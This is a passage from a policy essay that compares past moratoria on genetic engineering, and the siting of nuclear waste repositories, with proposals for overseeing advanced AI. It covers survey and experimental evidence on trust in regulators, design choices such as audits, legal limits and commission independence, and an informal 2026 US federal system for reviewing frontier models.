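Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops has lasted much longer than five years. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) said the first extension, proposed by the government, should "win time" to develop scientific principles. In 2025, the lower house voted 153–42 for a further extension. bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* gives nearly the same justification, which is to gain time for new risk-based rules. The committee behind the bill had proposed only a two-year extension, but the government, which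 had opposed the original moratorium, argued for five.

Switzerland's parliament agreed to extend the moratorium on growing GM plants commercially, which now runs until the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The moratorium was originally set for five years and will have lasted 25 by then.

The extensions may not reflect the public's wishes. In 2021, Angela Bearth, who studies consumer behaviour at ETH Zurich, said on Life Science Zurich's site that Swiss consumers probably accept GM crops more than the media suggest. But few people have an urgent reason to end the moratorium. Researchers can still run field trials and shops can sell approved GM food, so the moratorium mainly restricts farmers who might want to plant the crops. The main farmers' association supported the original initiative.

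After two decades, Switzerland still has not agreed on how to regulate GM crops. In 2025, the government proposed a permanent system for newer breeding techniques in a draft law. According to naturalsciences.ch, every plant bred this way would need an environmental risk assessment, and consumers would have to be able to recognise the products. The industry association scienceindustries complains that the draft would make the techniques much harder to use, while the EU has now adopted more permissive rules.

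### Nuclear waste: the right to say no

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for so long that several countries plan to bury it deep underground, but it is difficult to find communities that will accept it. Local people have to rely on assurances from a company and a government about events far in the future, and if those assurances are wrong, nobody can easily move the waste.

Finland let municipalities refuse to host its nuclear waste repository. According to the American national laboratory PNNL, the site search began with the whole country and narrowed to detailed investigations at four sites. All four were suitable on safety and geological grounds, so Posiva, the company responsible, could consider local acceptance when choosing. It picked Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, whose council voted 20–7 in favour in January 2000.

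In Sweden, the nuclear industry first met strong opposition. KUNC's *In Sweden, A Tempered Approach To Nuclear Waste* (2011) reports that local people told the industry to start again with public participation and a predictable process, and that it did. In 2009, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste chose a site in the municipality of Östhammar.

The United States took almost the opposite approach. In 1987, Congress directed the government to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The New York Times' *Finland Works Quietly to Bury Its Nuclear Reactor Waste* describes this as effectively overruling the opposition. Nevada's politicians fought the project for years, and the Obama administration cut off its funding. In 2017, the Trump administration wanted to revive it, but without Nevada's consent its future remained uncertain.

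A right to refuse can make people more willing to consider a project. Suppose a town thinks a repository is equally likely to turn out well, worth +10 to the town, or badly, worth −20. If agreeing to a site investigation commits the town to the repository, the expected value of agreeing is −5, and the town should object immediately. If the town can wait for the results and refuse a bad site, it gets +10 half the time and 0 the other half, so agreeing to the investigation is worth +5.

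With a veto, the town in this example does not have to believe the company's promises in advance, even though it has not become more trusting. It still has to believe the results of the investigation, so the veto would help much less if the town thought the company would hide bad news.

The Nordic countries were also more trusting to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the veto contributed. Lehtonen (2019), in *History Trust and Mistrust Lessons From Radioactive Waste Disposal Megaprojects*, argues that each country's history of trust and mistrust made confidence easier to build in Finland and Sweden and harder to build in France and the United Kingdom. Elaborate efforts to win trust failed in the United Kingdom. Lehtonen also sees a use for "healthy mistrust", in which citizens keep watch on a project without rejecting it outright.

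Eurajoki and Östhammar were also unusual because both already had nuclear power stations. *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance* calls such communities "nuclear oases" and describes them as part of the Swedish approach. People there already knew the industry and often depended on it for work. But Kari (2020), who surveyed Eurajoki residents, found that their acceptance also depended on the community's broader well-being, including its relationship with the company.

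New Mexico provides some evidence that sharing power can help in the United States too. It accepted the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste from the American weapons programme. Beyond Nuclear's *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories* (2025) explains that the state gained authority over waste that is both chemically hazardous and radioactive, so the repository needed a permit from the state's environment department, which reassured state officials that it was safe. National differences in trust cannot explain why New Mexico accepted a repository and Nevada did not, because both states have the same federal government. Many other differences between the two cases could explain it, including the kind of waste.

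### Why some halts end and others continue

The three halts differed in what would end them and in who had a reason to want them over.

| Halt | How it was supposed to end | Who had most to gain from ending it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | A review board would report within months | Two powerful local universities | Ended after about six months; the oversight committee still exists |
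| European Union, about 1998–2004 | Governments would agree on new laws | Companies with products awaiting approval | Ended after about six years, over continuing disagreement |
| Switzerland, 2005 to at least 2030 | A five-year limit would expire | Plant-breeding companies and some researchers | Parliament has repeatedly extended it |

An end date alone did not ensure that a moratorium would end. The moratoria in Cambridge and Switzerland both had end dates, but the Cambridge board only had to decide whether to accept, reject or strengthen a set of federal guidelines. Swiss legislators had to write new rules themselves, and each time the moratorium was due to expire, they could avoid a difficult argument by extending it for a few more years.

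The burden of the halt also mattered. Harvard and MIT wanted to continue their research, and a few years later companies wanted rules stable enough to build under. In Switzerland, the few people who would have benefited from GM crops could not overcome a popular moratorium that required no sacrifice from most voters.

On this reasoning, a national halt to advanced AI would be less likely than the Swiss moratorium to continue through inertia, because very large companies would press to end it. But that pressure could also end it before a competent regulator was ready. The Sanders–Casar bill would keep its halt in place until an agency is running and has clear rules. That condition is more demanding than an expiry date, though Congress could remove it at any time. Sanders's data centre moratorium lasts until Congress passes a law, so the legislators who have to agree on the rules also decide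 when it ends, much as they did with the EU's halt.

Local oversight in Massachusetts also depended on the courts and Congress allowing it. In the 1980s, the state's highest court upheld a Cambridge ban on testing certain toxic chemicals and ruled that federal law did not prevent stricter local health rules. That decision strengthened the legal basis for the recombinant DNA ordinances. If Congress had preempted local rules on genetic research, as some of its members now propose to do with state AI laws, Cambridge could not have enforced its ordinance.

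The role of trust is less clear. In Cambridge and the EU, distrust came before the halt, but writers looking back would expect to find that, and they had no survey that could show whether distrustful people were more likely to want a halt. The only survey that could, in Switzerland, found no significant effect. The four cases also overlap, since two concern GM crops and the debate in each influenced the other.

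Cambridge also had the advantage that its fears did not come true. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the city let the company expand. Fifty years of research without a known public health disaster would have made almost any regulator look competent. A committee would find it much harder to keep the public's trust if it approved an AI system that then caused serious harm, and Cambridge's experience offers little guidance on whether it could.

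## Building AI oversight that distrustful citizens accept

Oversight is durable if the body in charge keeps its powers, staff and public acceptance through changes of government and after a visible failure. A national AI regulator would probably face harder tests of its durability than Cambridge's committee on genetic research did.

A body can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, Congress could leave an agency's legal powers alone but cut its budget until it had no staff to use them. Acceptance is weaker than approval, since people can dislike a decision and still be willing to let the same agency make the next one. Durability doesn't guarantee quality, because an agency that the industry has captured may last a long time.

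Average trust is a poor guide to whether an agency would survive a change of government. In AP-NORC polls on information from federal agencies, the two parties' trust moved sharply in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026, but the average would have fallen only from 49% to 45% if the parties were equal in size. Trust among supporters of the party out of power matters more, because that party may soon control the agency's budget. That trust was 26% among Republicans in 2024 and 41% among Democrats in 2026.

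### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% of respondents gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, including 48% who gave a 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

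"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, and some evidence supports this. The list had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had no better answer to choose. People who attached more importance to American leadership in AI were more likely to choose each of the other options over "none of the above", even a foreign government. People who want America to lead have no obvious reason to put a foreign government in charge, so this looks more like a difference in how interested people were in the subject.

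But taken literally, "none of the above" expresses distrust, and another result fits that reading better. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were multiplied by 1.23, and their odds of choosing the US government by 1.12. The odds for private firms were multiplied by 0.91, so people who cared more about monitoring leaned more towards "none of the above" over companies. If everyone who gave that answer lacked an opinion, a stronger wish for monitoring should arguably have raised the odds for every overseer, including private firms.

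The answers may also reflect the question's wording, since to "manage and operate" AI systems is to run them, not to regulate the companies that do. Many supporters of a ban presumably think nobody should run such systems, so they could only answer "none of the above". People who want strict federal regulation might still not want the government to operate AI itself, so these answers are weak evidence about support for a federal regulator.

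The answer probably combines people with no view, people who trust nobody and people who want a ban. The published analysis includes no measure of trust in government that could separate these groups, but adding "don't know" and "nobody should operate them" to the list would help. Separating them matters because a good regulator might win over people with no view much more easily than people who trust nobody. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, so the distrustful group may not be small.

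*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the companies to do it. People could choose more than one, so at least 20% must have chosen both experts and the government.

The same people were less suspicious about who writes the rules, with 54% choosing the government and 53% choosing companies working together. This distinction is reasonable because anyone can read a published rule, but people who see only a test result have to trust the tester. Gallup did not ask who should choose or pay the independent experts, though the answer could affect how independent they seem.

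### What raises trust in a regulator

TiGRE, a European research project on trust in regulation, tested whether people trust a regulator more when it is tough. *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which had 5,765 participants in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. They read about a vegetable grower who used too much pesticide, a bank that failed to stop money laundering, and a hospital that lost patients' data to hackers.

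The researchers randomly varied whether the country's real regulator interpreted the rules strictly or flexibly, whether it imposed a high fine or gave a warning, and whether it heard the offender's side first. A control group read nothing about enforcement.

Reading about enforcement did not significantly change trust overall. A fine produced 0.14 points more trust than a warning on a seven-point scale, and a strict interpretation produced 0.13 points more than a flexible one. Hearing the offender's side had no consistent effect. Trust in the food regulator was about 1.1 points higher in the Netherlands than in Israel, roughly eight times the difference between a fine and a warning.

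An earlier report on the experiment, *Effects of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles on citizen trust* (Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp, 2022), found stronger effects in Israel and Denmark, where trust was lower. If that pattern holds generally, toughness might help more in the United States. But fines significantly raised trust in the financial regulator in Norway and the Netherlands, the two most trusting countries, and did not in Israel.

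Publishing regulators' decisions had a larger effect in a Dutch experiment with 1,546 people. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, covered the national regulators of financial markets, health care and education. A control group read only a general description of one regulator. Everyone else read that the regulator had given an offender a second chance and later made a decision about a penalty. Some of them also read how the regulator had reached this decision, why, or both.

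The information accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Assuming the five groups were equal in size, people who read about the decisions were about a third of a standard deviation more trusting than the control group. The effect was significant for the education and health regulators but not for the financial one. The education regulator, whose decision to fine a school was the most controversial, was the only one for which giving reasons raised trust more than other information did.

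This experiment cannot isolate the effect of openness, because people who read about the decisions also learned that the regulator had caught an offender and acted. The result for finance is discouraging for AI oversight, since the researchers suggest finance may be too abstract and technical for the information to make the regulator seem less remote, and the same could be true of testing AI models.

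Other results on openness are mixed. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) reports two experiments about freedom of information. The results contradicted the researchers' expectations, and they concluded that the popular belief that transparency benefits trust needs more scrutiny. But in *Transparency and citizen support for public agencies*, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Swedlund argue from three experiments with 2,058 British people that aid agencies can increase support for foreign aid by being more open.

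Secrecy may reduce public acceptance more than openness increases it. *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports an experiment on the proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Secret negotiations made people rate the agreement lower, whatever its outcome.

Lasting acceptance also depends on how a regulator responds to failure. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) had 1,568 Danes read about failures such as pesticide poisoning from broccoli and a leak of hospital data. The regulator then stayed silent, made an excuse, justified its conduct, apologised or promised action. When the regulator was accused of being too lenient, a justification or a promise of action worked best, and each produced more trust than silence in two of the three cases. The response made no significant difference when the financial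 regulator was accused of being too strict.

The Danish experiment described only regulators that had failed, so it cannot show how much a failure reduces trust. A good explanation may also help much less after an AI disaster than after a case of contaminated broccoli.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

These experiments measured trust in existing regulators. None tested whether a design feature would lead distrustful people to accept an AI agency instead of a ban, so the case for each design below rests partly on inference.

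| Design | Closest evidence | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed legal limits | Experiment: strict regulators gain slightly more trust | Limits in law would reassure people who distrust the agency |
| Moratorium with exit conditions | History of earlier halts | Stated conditions would help people accept the regulator that follows |
| Independent audits | Polls: most Americans want independent testing | Audits would increase trust in the regulator |
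| Published decisions | Experiments: mixed, with gains for two of three Dutch regulators | An AI agency would gain in the same way |
| Local consent | Comparison of nuclear waste sites | The right to refuse, and not existing trust, made the difference |
| Insulation from politicians | Surveys: many people like rule by experts | An independent AI agency would keep both parties' trust |

A legislature can set some limits in law and leave everything else to a regulator, as Cambridge did when it banned the most hazardous genetic experiments. For people who distrust officials, the fixed limits cap the damage a bad official can do.

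Writing limits that stay relevant is difficult. Many proposals base them on the computing power used to train a model, because a developer knows it in advance and outsiders can measure it. But Tech Policy Press points out that developers can structure their training to stay below a threshold, that better algorithms need less computing power, and that later adjustments can make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold. It recommends pairing any threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and letting officials update the criteria.

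Letting the agency update the limits restores some of the discretion the limits were meant to remove. One compromise would be to let the agency tighten a limit on its own but let only Congress relax it. This should appeal to people who expect the industry to capture the agency, but not to people who fear an overzealous regulator. It could also delay useful products for years until Congress acts.

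A moratorium could give Congress time to build the agency, but the condition for ending it has to be something outsiders can check. They can see whether an agency has hired its testers and published its review process, whereas people could keep arguing about whether AI is "proven safe". But a condition that is easy to check is also easier to meet on paper, with an agency that has staff and procedures but no real influence. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency is not ready by the deadline, since people who distrust the companies would want the moratorium to continue and people who distrust the government would want it to end.

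Independent audits help most when the auditor does not share the agency's weaknesses. In the earlier example, one citizen chose a ban over an agency because the agency had only a 40% chance of working and needed more than 54%. Now suppose the citizen gives an outside auditor a 50% chance of doing its job, and that either body can stop a dangerous system.

If the agency and the auditor fail independently, both fail 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), so oversight works 70% of the time and the citizen prefers it to the ban. But if pressure from the same companies affects both, the agency may succeed only when the auditor also does. Oversight then works 50% of the time, and the citizen still chooses the ban. An auditor whom the company picks and pays may therefore do little to reassure someone who suspects the agency of favouring the company.

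An auditor's findings also have to reach someone who will act on them, which is one reason to publish them along with the agency's decisions. Publication lets outsiders check for favouritism and gives a company grounds to challenge a bad decision. It also makes mistakes more visible, could expose trade secrets, and may push officials towards the decision that is easiest to defend.

Local consent suits data centres better than AI models, because a released model can cause harm anywhere and no single town could meaningfully consent to it. With data centres, a right to refuse may make residents more willing to consider a project, as it may have done with nuclear waste. But neighbouring towns may suffer some of the harm without having a vote, and developers can move to places with less power to refuse, such as rural Texas.

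The hardest choice is how far to protect a regulator from politicians. Suppose a commission has five members who serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A president fills four seats in a four-year term and has appointed a majority by the third year. If members serve ten years and a seat opens every two years, the president fills only two. Longer terms therefore make an agency less likely to change direction after each election, as long as the president cannot dismiss members early.

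A drawback of an independent commission is that voters cannot easily replace bad regulators, as Georgians did by electing new members to their utility commission. The most distrustful people may also see the commission as part of the same elite. As a compromise, elected politicians could set the limits and the agency could decide individual cases, with courts reviewing its decisions. But politicians might then delay acting on expert advice, as they did with advice from the European Food Safety Authority.

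### The informal federal system

In 2026, the federal government began to control the release of the most capable AI models without a law from Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the policy to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" for reviewing such models. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

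Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, had been public for three days. The order effectively took both models off the market until the government lifted the controls around the start of July. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

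Leading AI companies agreed to the framework at the White House in August, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to new models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covered and who could see it. In November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding information about it.

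Unlike a blunt rule, this system lets officials block or delay a model under criteria that the public cannot see. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision "entirely arbitrary" and says officials used no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or punishing a company they disliked.

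The system is also not very durable. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order provides a framework for a workable system but does not make it mandatory. A later president could abandon the system or use it for other purposes without Congress's approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for the administration that inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which needs no new law.

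Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, raises a similar worry from the left. He imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but suspicious citizens cannot rule it out.

Criticism from both left and right suggests that the system would struggle to keep support after a change of government. Fortune quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, another free-market think tank, who expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants civilian-led oversight under the FRONTIER Act. These critics work on policy, though, and pollsters do not seem to have asked whether the secrecy makes ordinary Americans more likely to support a ban.

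### The case for secrecy and speed

The administration has not explained why it withheld the framework, though Fortune mentions national security as a possible reason. There is a serious argument for keeping parts of it secret. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and an attacker could learn which dangerous abilities the tests do not cover. The June decision apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around a model's safeguards, and publishing that report at once could have helped people misuse the model.

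Speed matters too. The president signed the order within about two months of Anthropic's announcement, far faster than Congress usually passes a major law. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 became public. If officials had needed to publish their reasons and hold a hearing first, a dangerous model would have stayed available for longer. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

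These arguments justify hiding test questions and security flaws, but they don't obviously justify hiding the list of covered models or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Auditors with security clearances could check the classified tests. Officials could also restrict a model first and explain later. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The strength of these safeguards would depend largely on how long a restriction could last before anyone outside the administration reviewed it.

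Fast, informal action also has legal and practical limits. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. Voluntary cooperation doesn't reach everyone. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Mandatory rules for such models would also be difficult. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. If an open model caused a disaster, the public might well blame federal regulators who had no authority over it.

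According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, both OpenAI and Anthropic say they are working with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. A more predictable process would help the companies plan, but the public still could not check whether it was fair unless the government published it.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has taken a more open approach. Its new law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Anyone can read the law, and a new governor cannot cancel it alone. It also comes closer than the federal system to the independent testing that most Americans told Gallup they wanted.

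However, the audits do not begin until 2028, and a yearly audit could miss problems in models that a company releases between audits. An audit requirement also does not provide the power to stop a release, which federal officials used in June. The law could therefore complement a federal agency but not replace one.

The future of the Illinois audit requirement also depends on the federal government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the Illinois law and similar ones from California and New York into federal law, strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then preempt state laws. If Congress kept the audit requirement, it would apply nationwide. But preemption would also remove a safeguard, because state laws can stay in force when a new administration loses interest in oversight. If Congress preempted the Illinois law before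 2028 without keeping the requirement, the law's first audits would never take place.
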